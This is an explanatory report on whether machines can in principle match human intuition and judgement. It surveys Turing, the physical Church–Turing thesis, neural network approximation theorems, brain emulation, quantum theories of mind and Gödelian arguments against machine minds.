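# Can AI in principle match the human brain at intuition and judgement?

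## What the question asks and what each side claims

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the first electronic computers about whether a machine could do everything a human mind does. Intuition and judgement are hard cases because neither looks much like calculation. Intuition is a judgement that comes quickly, without steps the person can report. For example, an experienced nurse sees that a patient is about to get worse but cannot explain how she knows. Judgement in general means reaching a conclusion or making a choice where no agreed procedure determines the answer, as when an editor chooses between two good manuscripts.

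In June 2025 Ilya Sutskever argued that machines could match the brain, in a speech at the University of Toronto, which was giving him an honorary degree. The university's *Ilya Sutskever, a leader in AI and its responsible development* recounts that he helped to develop AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in images far better than its rivals in 2012, and later co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. "The brain is a biological computer," he told the audience, as The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* reported, and he asked why a digital computer could not do the same things. He concluded that an AI could learn whatever he or anyone listening could learn, and would in time do everything people do. He guessed that this would take three, five or perhaps ten years, and called the AI of the day "so deficient".

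Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, publicly disputed the premise. He and the physicist Roger Penrose had developed a theory that consciousness comes from quantum events in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside brain cells. *Neuroscience needs a revolution*, a page on a University of Oxford site that presents the theory, grants that the simplified brain cells that AI imitates may be suitable for "non-conscious algorithmic functions". Sutskever was talking about what machines will be able to do, while Hameroff's theory concerns what produces experience, so a person could accept both unless some task turns out to need consciousness.

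### Three meanings of "match"

A machine matches people in performance if it does a task as well as they do, whatever its internal method. It matches them in mechanism if it does the task by the same internal process as the brain. It matches them in conscious experience if doing the task feels like something to the machine, as it does to a person. A machine can match people in one of these ways without matching them in the others. For example, a pocket calculator adds as well as a clerk but works quite differently and presumably feels nothing.

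The rest of this report is about performance. Mechanism still matters as evidence, because a machine that reproduced the brain's process closely enough should perform as the brain does. Consciousness matters only where someone argues that a task cannot be done well without it.

### Brains and neural networks

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own. Its main signal is the spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along the cell's output fibre. At synapses, the junctions between neurons, a spike usually triggers the release of a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience. Neuroscientists think much of what a person learns is stored in those changes.

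An artificial neural network is a computer program loosely modelled on this arrangement. Each of its units is a simple formula that multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights correspond roughly to synaptic strengths. Most such networks have no equivalent of the timing of individual spikes.

Training sets the values of the weights. The network produces an output for an example, a formula called the loss function measures how wrong the output is, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating this over a vast number of examples produces a working program whose rules nobody wrote down.

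A large language model is a network of this kind, trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, which Sutskever described to Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), the model tries a problem, perhaps taking thousands of steps, and produces a solution. The solution receives a grade, and that single grade is the training signal for every step.

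### Turing's replies of 1950

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had developed much of the theory of computing, gave the debate its modern form. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague, with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play this "imitation game" so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

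This is a test of performance, and Turing defended it as one. He quoted the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal the brain until it could write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that teachers already use oral examinations to tell whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion", and that a machine could sit the same examination. He accepted that consciousness holds mysteries but did not think anyone had to solve them before answering his question.

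Two of the objections Turing discussed bear directly on intuition. One, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour, is that no set of rules can tell a person what to do in every circumstance. A person may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault may light both together, and whatever the person then decides may cause another difficulty later. Turing agreed, but denied that this shows people are not machines. As he reconstructed the reasoning, anyone who lived by a definite set of rules would be no better than a machine. Since there are no such rules, people cannot be machines. The conclusion does not follow, because living by a set of rules may be only one way of being a machine.

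Turing traced the mistake to a confusion between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can know and act on, such as "stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as that a man will squeak if pinched. A machine needs only laws of behaviour, and a person can obey those without being able to state any of them. Observation also cannot show that such laws are missing. Turing had put a small program on the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage, that followed exact instructions to answer any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

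This reply applies well to intuition, which by definition comes without steps the person can report. We therefore know of no rules of conduct for it, but that leaves open whether the brain runs on laws a computer could follow. The reply removes one reason for thinking people are not machines, but it is not a reason to think they are. It also leaves programmers with a practical difficulty, because they can't type in rules that nobody can state. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later built a long critique of AI on that difficulty.

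The other objection is that the nervous system is continuous, whereas a digital computer is a discrete-state machine, which moves in jumps from one definite state to another. A small error about the size of an impulse arriving at a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it, so a digital imitation might soon drift away from the original.

Turing replied with the example of a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which calculated without discrete steps. A digital computer could not predict its exact output but could give the right sort of answer. Asked for the value of pi, the computer might choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, giving 3.14 a probability of 0.55 and the others smaller ones. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

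Whether a computer can imitate a brain depends on what the imitation has to do. If a computer had to forecast the exact thought a particular person will have next Tuesday, tiny errors could make the forecast wrong. To judge as well as that person does, it only has to produce answers of the same quality, and the brain's own answers vary from one occasion to the next. Turing's example shows that being continuous is not by itself an advantage an interrogator could detect, but it does not prove that a digital machine can reach that quality on every task.

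### Four questions inside "in principle"

In a BBC radio talk the following year, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), Turing gave an early version of Sutskever's argument. A digital computer can imitate any rival calculating machine, given a program that works out what that machine would do. So if brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing said that people could quite reasonably challenge several of the assumptions in this, and he named them. Together with a point from his 1950 paper, they divide the words "in principle" into four questions:

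1. Can a computer do what the brain does?
2. Can anyone afford the computing power?
3. Can anyone find the right program?
4. Does a machine need the brain's method at all?

The argument works only for machines whose behaviour one could in principle predict by calculation, which raises the question of what a computer can do. Turing noted that the astronomer Arthur Eddington had denied that the brain is such a machine, arguing that quantum mechanics makes some events unpredictable even in theory.

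Turing thought in 1951 that imitating a brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, mainly because of the storage needed. In his 1950 paper he cited estimates of the brain's storage capacity from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, and he favoured the low end. He was less worried about speed, because the computer parts he compared with nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells.

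He thought the program was the real difficulty. In the talk, he compared programming a computer to behave like a brain to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while on a desert island, without enough paper and without knowing what to put on it. He thought this was the wisest reason to object to the phrase "electronic brain", and said he fully agreed with the objection. He proposed programming something like a child's mind and teaching it, instead of writing out the adult mind by hand. At his rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, writing out the adult mind would have taken sixty people fifty years, even with no wasted pages. He foresaw that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine, which describes modern training rather well.

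The question about method comes from an objection Turing raised to his own test, the imitation game. A machine might fail the game because it thinks very differently from a person. Turing called this objection very strong, but saw no need to be troubled by it if some machine could play the game well anyway.

If no computer could reproduce what the brain does, no amount of money or time would make it possible to copy it. If the power cost too much or the program proved too hard to find, a machine with human judgement would be possible in principle but not in practice. If a machine doesn't need the brain's method, the obstacles to copying a brain matter much less, though someone still has to find another method.

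### The two main positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, hold that biology is not special. Their short answer appears in *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book. They argue that brains consist of parts that people can study. The brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses, and much about it remains unexplained, but a gap in present knowledge is not evidence that the unexplained parts "run on magic". They write that intelligence also has parts, including algorithms and individual computations that our brains carry out without our knowing how.

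Yudkowsky and Soares then add a second argument that does not depend on the first. Even if some aspect of biological reasoning were very hard to build into a machine, AI might still surpass people by doing the same work another way. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, found its winning moves very differently from how he found his. They care about whether machines become able to predict and steer the world, which a machine could do while lacking many human features.

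Deep Blue is good evidence that a task people do partly by feel can also be done without it. But chess is only one task, and its fixed rules and undisputed results let the programmers test a method by counting wins. Choosing whom to hire has neither fixed rules nor an undisputed result, and the outcome may take years to appear. We would have to test machines on judgements of that kind to find out whether they can also be made without feel.

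Those who hold the other position accept that the brain is physical but think its intuition rests on optimisations that nobody yet understands. Sutskever himself gave some of the best support for this view five months after his speech, when he told Patel that the models of that time "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they were far worse at applying what they had learnt to new situations. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it, but has a less successful career than a student who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He also said that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, without an outside teacher grading each move, because the teenager can already sense how well the driving is going.

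Sutskever thought emotion might supply part of this sense. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man stayed articulate and did fine on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. This is a single case retold from memory, so it can do little more than suggest a mechanism. If emotion does play this role, people have evolved a rough but reliable signal of whether things are going well, and good judgement depends on it.

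Adam Marblestone, a former neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, offered Patel a more specific hunch in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025). He said AI researchers favour mathematically simple loss functions, such as predicting the next token, whereas evolution may have given different areas of the brain many loss functions that switch on at different stages of development, setting each area a curriculum. He also raised the possibility that any area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can predict any part of its input from any other part, while a language model is built to predict only what comes next. Marblestone did not claim to know the answer. Sutskever leaned towards a different explanation, at least for mathematics and coding. People learn these well although their distant ancestors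 did neither, which he took as a hint that humans have a better general method of learning.

Neither man concluded that machines must fall short. Sutskever thought the way people learn was itself "a proof that it can be done", though he added that neurons may do more computing than researchers suppose, which would make the job harder. Their doubts are therefore about finding the right program and, to a lesser degree, having enough computing power. A person can think that nobody yet understands intuition and still expect a machine to have it one day.

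The claim that machines can never match human intelligence is much stronger, and ignorance of how the brain works cannot establish it. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) responds to the first edition of their book, whose core argument the second edition keeps. Rapaport thinks they show only that nobody can perfectly model the human brain with current mathematical techniques, which is a practical impossibility rather than a logical one. He adds that they have not ruled out other kinds of theory.

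## The argument that a computer can imitate any physical brain

Sutskever's remark that the brain is a biological computer is short for a longer argument. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern every change in it.
3. A universal computer, which can run any program if it has enough time and memory, can simulate any finite physical system.
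4. So a computer can do whatever the brain does, including intuition and judgement.

The last step is that a computer simulating a brain can also do the brain's tasks. This may look doubtful, because a simulation does not always do what the real thing does. A simulated storm, for example, doesn't make anyone wet. But a brain contributes to a task by producing a pattern of signals, which the body turns into a spoken diagnosis or a chess move. A computer that works out the same signals can send them to a loudspeaker or a robot arm.

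Many critics accept the first two premises. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject a version of the argument but call their own position a form of strict materialism. Their main objection is that nobody could ever obtain an adequate model of a brain to run. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which people often credit to Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, although they claimed something different.

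### From Church and Turing to Deutsch

In 1936 Turing and Church, an American logician, each proposed an exact definition of calculating by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for such a method. The method must consist of a finite number of exact instructions, and following them without error must give the result in a finite number of steps. A person must in principle be able to carry it out with only paper and pencil, and doing so must require no insight, intuition or ingenuity. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every method that meets the four conditions.

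The original thesis therefore covers exactly the work that needs no intuition, and leaves open whether a machine could do the rest. The philosopher John Searle, best known for denying that running a program is enough to produce a mind, overlooked this in 1992 when he wrote that Church's thesis trivially implies that a computer could simulate the brain. The thesis does not imply this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because Church and Turing argued only about what people can calculate by following rules.

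Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, relied on a different fact: logicians had defined computation in many ways, and all the definitions turned out to cover the same set of functions. Newell took this as a sign that no machine of any kind could compute more. But the definitions were all attempts to capture what a person can work out by following fixed rules, so their agreement is evidence about the limits of that method, not of every possible machine.

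A machine that can do more than a Turing machine is logically possible. If a machine took one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on, it would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds. It could determine whether any given program eventually stops or runs for ever by running all the program's steps and checking whether it stopped. No Turing machine can do this for every program. The obstacle to building the accelerating machine is physical, and we have no reason to think anyone could overcome it.

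The physicist David Deutsch made the claim about physics explicit in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). He proposed that a universal computing machine working by finite means can perfectly simulate every physical system that could exist in finite form. This is the physical Church–Turing thesis, also known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. By "perfectly simulate" he meant that some program makes the machine statistically indistinguishable from the system in any experiment that examines only their inputs and outputs, so the definition concerns performance.

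Deutsch presented this as an empirical claim with the same standing as the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, because nobody can try the infinitely many programs that might simulate a puzzling system. But we would have to reject the principle if a theory that contradicted it passed its own tests. He saw nothing paradoxical in a physical device that computes what Turing machines cannot. He also noted that even ordinary calculators are possible only because the laws of physics happen to allow objects that can carry out addition and multiplication.

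An ordinary Turing machine does not meet Deutsch's strict standard. In classical physics, a quantity such as position can take any value on a continuous scale. A Turing machine has only as many possible finite inputs as there are whole numbers, which is too few to label every position. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, which uses quantum states directly, and argued that it could meet the standard. Under a weaker version of the thesis, a Turing machine need only be able to simulate any finite physical system to whatever accuracy we choose. The weaker version is enough here, because a machine with good judgement need not be a perfect copy of anyone.

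The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an open question whether even the weaker version is true. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the standard wave equation in three dimensions can lead from a computable starting state to behaviour that no Turing machine can calculate. Nobody knows whether such a starting state can occur in nature. On the other side, Turing's student Robin Gandy argued in 1980 that any deterministic machine with discrete parts is computable if its parts have a minimum size and no influence travels faster than light. *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, 2018) concludes that his argument does not work and that his claim, too, is an open empirical hypothesis.

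The third premise is therefore a conjecture, but Deutsch found it consistent with what physicists knew of the interactions in nature, and the proposed exceptions remain speculative. Anyone who uses such an exception to argue that AI cannot match human intuition has to show that the brain contains one and that it makes people better at something.

### What a neural network can represent

A mathematical result about neural networks seems to let us avoid these questions about physics. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. According to the theorem, a network with one layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, over a limited range of inputs, if the layer has enough units.

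In symbols, let f be a continuous function that turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers, and let K be a closed and bounded set of inputs. Then for any margin of error ε greater than zero there is a network

g(x) = C·σ(A·x + b)

such that |f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K. Here A and C are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and σ is the formula that each unit in the middle layer applies to its total input. The formula σ can be any continuous function that is not a polynomial.

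Suppose f is the price that an experienced valuer would put on a house, given its floor area, its age and its distance from a station. If the price varies continuously with these, some network will match her valuation to within a pound for every house in the range. The theorem proves only that such a network exists. It does not guarantee that training on 500 of her past valuations will find the right weights, and this version sets no limit on how many units the network may need.

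The theorem also does not cover houses outside K. Two networks that agree on every house up to 300 square metres may value a mansion very differently. The valuer's judgement may also change after a market crash, in which case there was no fixed f to approximate. Someone could add the state of the market to the inputs, but would then need to know which other changes to add. Landgrebe and Smith raise these three problems of training, range and stability, and they are right that the theorem solves none of them.

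Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval, so this property is not enough to show that a system will soon have good judgement. The theorem about networks removes one possible objection, that they are too simple in form to represent a skill like the valuer's. It does not solve the harder problem Turing identified, which is finding the program.

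### Copying the brain piece by piece

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave a version of the argument in which AI is made by emulating the brain, so nobody has to search for a new program. His premises are that the human brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it before long (by which he meant within centuries), and that if we emulate it, there will be AI of at least human level. He concluded that there will be such AI before long unless something like a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it.

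Chalmers defined a machine as a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways, and every other organ of the body appears to be one. An emulation needs much less than Deutsch's perfect simulation, because it copies the brain's internal processes only in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. The weakest premise is the one about our future capacity. Chalmers supported it by pointing to steady progress in understanding and simulating biological machinery, with no limit in sight, but this is a forecast about science and engineering that could be wrong even if the physical Church–Turing thesis is true.

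All three premises concern behaviour, because Chalmers measured intelligence wholly by the outputs a system produces and is disposed to produce. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block had argued that a system might behave exactly as we do and yet lack understanding or consciousness. Even if they are right, such a system would match people in performance. Chalmers conceded that consciousness could matter if something non-physical in the mind helps to steer the brain, because a copy of the physical parts might then behave differently. He saw little evidence for such an influence but did not think the matter entirely settled.

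Fifteen years earlier, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) had imagined gradually replacing his neurons with silicon chips, each doing precisely the same local job as the neuron it replaced. Tiny converters turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip computes a response, and other converters turn the response back into signals that neighbouring neurons can use. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, the chips can communicate digitally without converters between them. Repeating this eventually gives a system with no neurons. If other brain cells also affect the processing, chips replace them too.

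The first claim is that the person talks and acts as before at every stage, because each new part responds to its inputs as the old part did. Chalmers was mainly interested in a second claim, that the person's conscious experience also stays the same. He reasoned that if the final silicon system felt nothing, experience must either vanish suddenly when one particular neuron is replaced or fade along the way. A sudden loss seemed arbitrary to him. Fading would produce someone like "Joe", who praises the bright red and yellow uniforms at a basketball game while seeing only a dull pink. Joe would be rational and attentive, but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.

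In a second scenario, a switch connects Chalmers's brain either to a small neural circuit or to its silicon copy. If the two produced different experiences of colour, the colours he saw would "dance" as someone flipped the switch back and forth, but he would notice nothing, because every process that could lead him to remark on a change would run as before. Chalmers found the outcomes of both scenarios so implausible that he concluded that experience depends on how a system's parts interact, whatever they are made of. He offered this as a plausibility argument, not a proof.

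For performance, we can ignore the colours, but we need to examine more closely whether the chips could work. The thought experiment assumes that each chip does its neuron's job. If chips can do this, it follows almost automatically that behaviour stays the same, and if they cannot, the case is impossible. Searle had suggested that replacement might gradually paralyse the patient. Chalmers set this aside as irrelevant to his principle, which covers only systems that keep the brain's organisation, and he did the same with the suggestion that neurons might do something uncomputable. Both possibilities still matter to whether a machine can match people.

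Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers's principle is even compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells could have the organisation that consciousness requires. So the thought experiment cannot show that silicon is good enough. But it does reduce a vague question about minds to the more definite question of whether any component of the brain responds to its inputs in a way that no artificial component could reproduce.

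### Quantum effects

The best-known proposal for such a component comes from Penrose and Hameroff. Penrose argues from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel that human understanding includes something no computation can reproduce, and he looked for a physical process that could supply it. Their theory is mainly about consciousness, but it is therefore also about performance.

The proposed site is the microtubule, whose walls are made of a protein called tubulin. A tubulin molecule can take different shapes, and the theory holds that it can be in a superposition, a quantum state that combines two shapes at once. Many tubulins share one such state until it collapses into a definite outcome. Penrose attributes the collapse to gravity, through a process that is not part of established physics, and larger shared states collapse sooner. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, Hagan, Hameroff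 and Tuszyński give the example of a billion tubulins, whose shared state would collapse after about half a second. Roughly 1,000 neurons would supply that many if a tenth of their tubulin took part.

A superposition lasts that long only if it is isolated from its surroundings. Each stray particle that bounces off it carries away information about which state it is in, and the two states then no longer combine in ways that could affect a computation. Physicists call this decoherence. Engineers shield quantum computers and keep them extremely cold to limit decoherence, whereas the brain is warm and wet.

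Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how fast decoherence would happen in the brain for a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, sodium ions rush in through the membrane of its output fibre. He estimated from the fibre's typical size, exposed area and voltage change that about a million ions take part. The superposition would therefore put a million ions on both sides of a membrane roughly 10 nanometres thick. A single collision with a water molecule or another ion is enough to reveal which side an ion is on. With so many ions exposed to such collisions, the superposition would last about 10^-20 seconds.

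Tegmark calculated that quantum superpositions in microtubules would last about 10^-13 seconds. The brain processes he considered relevant to thought last 10^-3 to 10^-1 seconds, at least ten billion times longer. He concluded that the parts of the brain involved in thinking behave classically and that there is nothing fundamentally wrong with modelling them as ordinary neural networks.

In their 2002 reply, Hagan and colleagues agreed that superpositions of firing and non-firing neurons are unlikely, and said that no current quantum theory of the brain needs them. But they rejected Tegmark's figure for microtubules. He had modelled a kink travelling along the tube, in a superposition of places at least 24 nanometres apart. In their theory, the superposed positions of each atomic nucleus differ by only about the width of a nucleus, roughly ten million times less. They also objected that under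 his formula superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, the opposite of what physicists observe. Their corrected calculation gave a lifetime of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds.

Even this is at least ten times too short for the fastest of Tegmark's brain processes, and thousands of times too short for the half-second example. Hagan and colleagues' longer estimate of 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds depends on further assumptions, including that a gel of the protein actin forms around the microtubules and helps keep the surrounding water ordered. They also suggested that the cell's energy supply might counter decoherence, much as pumping energy into a laser does.

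Other physicists have not settled on the reply's numbers. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 comparison of the two sides, gives 10^-9 seconds for microtubules on one model and 10^-16 on another, so the answer depends heavily on the choice of model. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) agrees with Tegmark and calls the large-scale coherence that quantum computing would need in the brain "very implausible".

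Two experiments reported in 2024 gave the theory's supporters some encouragement. Philip Kurian and colleagues reported that microtubules fluoresce more efficiently under ultraviolet light than separate tubulin proteins do, and attributed this to a collective quantum effect at room temperature. Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College found that rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas if they had first received a drug that stabilises microtubules. The first result concerns how the protein responds to light, and the second could have an ordinary biochemical explanation. Neither experiment detected a quantum computation in a living brain or showed that one helps an animal make good choices.

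Even if the brain were a quantum computer of the kind Deutsch described, a Turing machine could still compute every function it computed, though perhaps far more slowly. Penrose's argument requires the collapse of the quantum state to do something uncomputable, which goes beyond quantum mechanics as physicists now understand it. Copeland and colleagues class his claim that physics is partly uncomputable as another open hypothesis.

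### Analog computation

An analog system works with continuously varying quantities, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. Some researchers suspect that these quantities give the brain extra computing power. In the 1990s the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann, at first with Eduardo Sontag, showed that a neural network could in theory compute more than any Turing machine if its weights were real numbers with infinitely many digits.

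The extra power comes from the information such a number can store. Each digit of a weight could record whether a particular computer program eventually stops. The hundredth digit, for example, would be 1 if the hundredth program stops and 0 if it runs for ever. A network that could read its own weight digit by digit could then tell, for every program, whether it stops, which no Turing machine can do. It would be looking up the answers, which someone or something would have had to put in the weight.

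To use the hundredth decimal digit, the network has to hold the weight steady to about one part in 10^100. Even a tiny random disturbance wipes out that digit and all the later ones. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that, under broad assumptions, any amount of such noise reduces analog networks to the power of finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states that can compute less than a Turing machine can. Neurons are full of colliding ions, as Tegmark's calculation illustrates, and their synapses are unreliable, so a brain seems unlikely to keep even twenty digits intact.

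Some defenders of quantum theories of the brain also doubt that the brain is purely analog, at least at synapses. Hagan and colleagues argue that a neuron releases its chemical messengers in separate packets, so a purely continuous description does not fit. In 1950, Turing answered the remaining worry, that a digital copy would drift away from the original brain.

### Biological computationalism

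Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru agree that the brain computes but deny that its computation is like a program that could run equally well on other hardware. In their view, which they call biological computationalism, the brain mixes separate events such as spikes with continuous chemical and electrical changes. Processes inside a cell and across the whole brain shape one another, and the need to save energy shapes them all. They argue that the brain therefore has no distinct layer of software that could be separated from its tissue.

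They argue mainly about consciousness, and applying their conclusions to performance takes a further argument. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Aru co-wrote, sorts fourteen objections to conscious computers by whether they concern a system's outputs for given inputs, its algorithm, or its physical make-up. It places the need for analog processing under algorithms, and biological complexity and quantum properties under physical make-up. A computer could have the wrong algorithm or make-up for consciousness and still give the right answers.

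An objection directly challenges a computer's ability to match the brain's performance only if it concerns inputs and outputs. Campero and colleagues place three objections in this category: that the mind does something uncomputable, that no computer can approximate the way a brain and its surroundings continually affect each other, and that the necessary function is too complex to compute in practice. They add that doubts about whether spikes capture everything relevant in the brain can belong at any of their levels, depending on what the doubter means. A biological computationalist could therefore argue that living tissue gives better answers, but would need evidence about the answers themselves.

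Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, also treat consciousness and intelligence as separate questions in principle, but add that a generally intelligent system seems to need many of the features theorists take as signs of consciousness. If that is right, engineers who build for performance may end up building some of the same structures. It does not follow that performance depends on being conscious.

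### Other machines, and the price of imitation

If, contrary to the evidence so far, the brain does use a process that no digital computer can simulate, other physical objects might be able to use it too. Deutsch pointed out that if a system's behaviour depended on a function that Turing machines cannot compute, people could in principle use that system to compute the function. Chalmers similarly replied to Penrose that engineers could build artificial systems that exploit any quantum processes the brain uses. Such systems would be machines, though not computers in the usual sense.

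To rule out every machine, a critic would have to show that the process works only in naturally grown brains. That might be true of some very delicate chemistry, but the arguments from quantum physics and continuous quantities do not show it. If those arguments succeeded, they would give us reason to doubt that today's chips are enough, which could matter a great deal to someone who expects AI to keep running on such chips.

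The physical Church–Turing thesis puts no limit on how long a simulation may take. A separate conjecture in computer science, the extended Church–Turing thesis, does. In one version reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a device solves a problem in time T, a Turing machine can solve it in time T^k, where k is a fixed number that depends on the problem. A simulation within this limit could still be too slow to be practical. If k is 3, a million steps on the device become a billion billion on the Turing machine.

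Quantum computers may violate the extended thesis without violating the original one. The obvious way to simulate a quantum system with n two-state parts on an ordinary computer is to track 2^n numbers. For 300 parts that is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If thinking depended on large quantum states in the brain, simulating it on an ordinary computer could be possible in principle but infeasible in practice.

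A brain contains roughly 10^26 interacting particles by Landgrebe and Smith's estimate, so an emulation would be practical only if it could leave out most of that detail without making the judgements worse. Chalmers thought in 1995 that modelling the brain neuron by neuron would probably be enough, and that a coarser model might be too. If Milinkovic and Aru are right that events inside the cell cannot be separated from the rest of the brain's activity, a faithful copy would have to include them and would need more computation.

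## Three proposed proofs that machines cannot match human minds

The physical Church–Turing thesis is a conjecture, so a proof that people can do something no computer can do would defeat the argument that rests on it. The philosopher John Lucas and, later, Roger Penrose tried to build such a proof from a theorem in logic. Two more recent arguments concern whether anyone could find the right program. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue that learning human-like behaviour from data would take impossibly long, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no amount of data would be enough.

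### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic fails to prove at least one true statement of arithmetic. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer can check any proposed proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

A computer can list all the theorems of a formal system by working through every possible proof. Conversely, if a computer prints mathematical statements as established truths, we can treat its output as the theorems of some formal system. Any limit on what formal systems can prove therefore also limits what such a computer can print.

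Gödel showed how to construct the missing truth. For a system F, the construction goes as follows:

1. Give every formula and every proof its own code number, much as a computer stores a text as a string of digits.
2. Checking a proof is now a calculation. "The number p encodes a proof of the formula with code number n" is a statement of arithmetic, and F can verify it whenever it is true.
3. Build a sentence G that is equivalent, within F, to "no number encodes a proof of G". The method resembles the trick by which a program can print its own text.
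4. Suppose F had a proof of G. That proof would have a code number, and F could verify this. F would then prove that G has a proof, which amounts to the negation of G, and so F would be inconsistent.
5. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G. But that is exactly what G states, so G is true.

Lucas argued in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961) that a person who follows these steps sees that G is true, although F cannot prove it. He concluded that the person can do something that the machine corresponding to F cannot. He thought of this as a contest in which an opponent may propose any machine as a model of Lucas's mind, and Lucas can find its Gödel sentence and recognise it as true. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

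The dispute is over the "if" in step 5. The reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. The person goes beyond what the machine can prove only by adding that F is in fact consistent. In 1960, Hilary Putnam made this objection to an earlier version of the argument.

We have good reasons to believe that a textbook system of arithmetic is consistent, but a machine could also establish this, since a system with stronger axioms can prove it. The case that matters is a system that reproduces everything a human mathematician can do. Its program might be so long and untidy that nobody reading it could tell whether it was consistent. Putnam made this point in his 1995 review of *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose had at most ruled out a program that we could recognise as sound, meaning one that proves only truths.

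Mathematicians have also been wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he thought were laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction. Penrose replied to such objections that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns the truths they would accept as unassailable. But that makes it an argument about an idealised mathematician. To match human performance, a machine need only do as well as actual mathematicians, who make mistakes. Turing had already observed in the late 1940s that Gödel's theorem limits machines that never make mistakes and does not show how intelligent a fallible machine could be.

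In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose gave a second argument, meant to avoid having to inspect the program. Suppose I am the system F. I am sure that my mathematical reasoning is sound, so I conclude that F is sound, and that F remains sound if I add the statement "I am F" to its axioms. Then I can see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system is me with the assumption that I am F, so it should be able to reach the same conclusion, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. Penrose inferred that I am not F.

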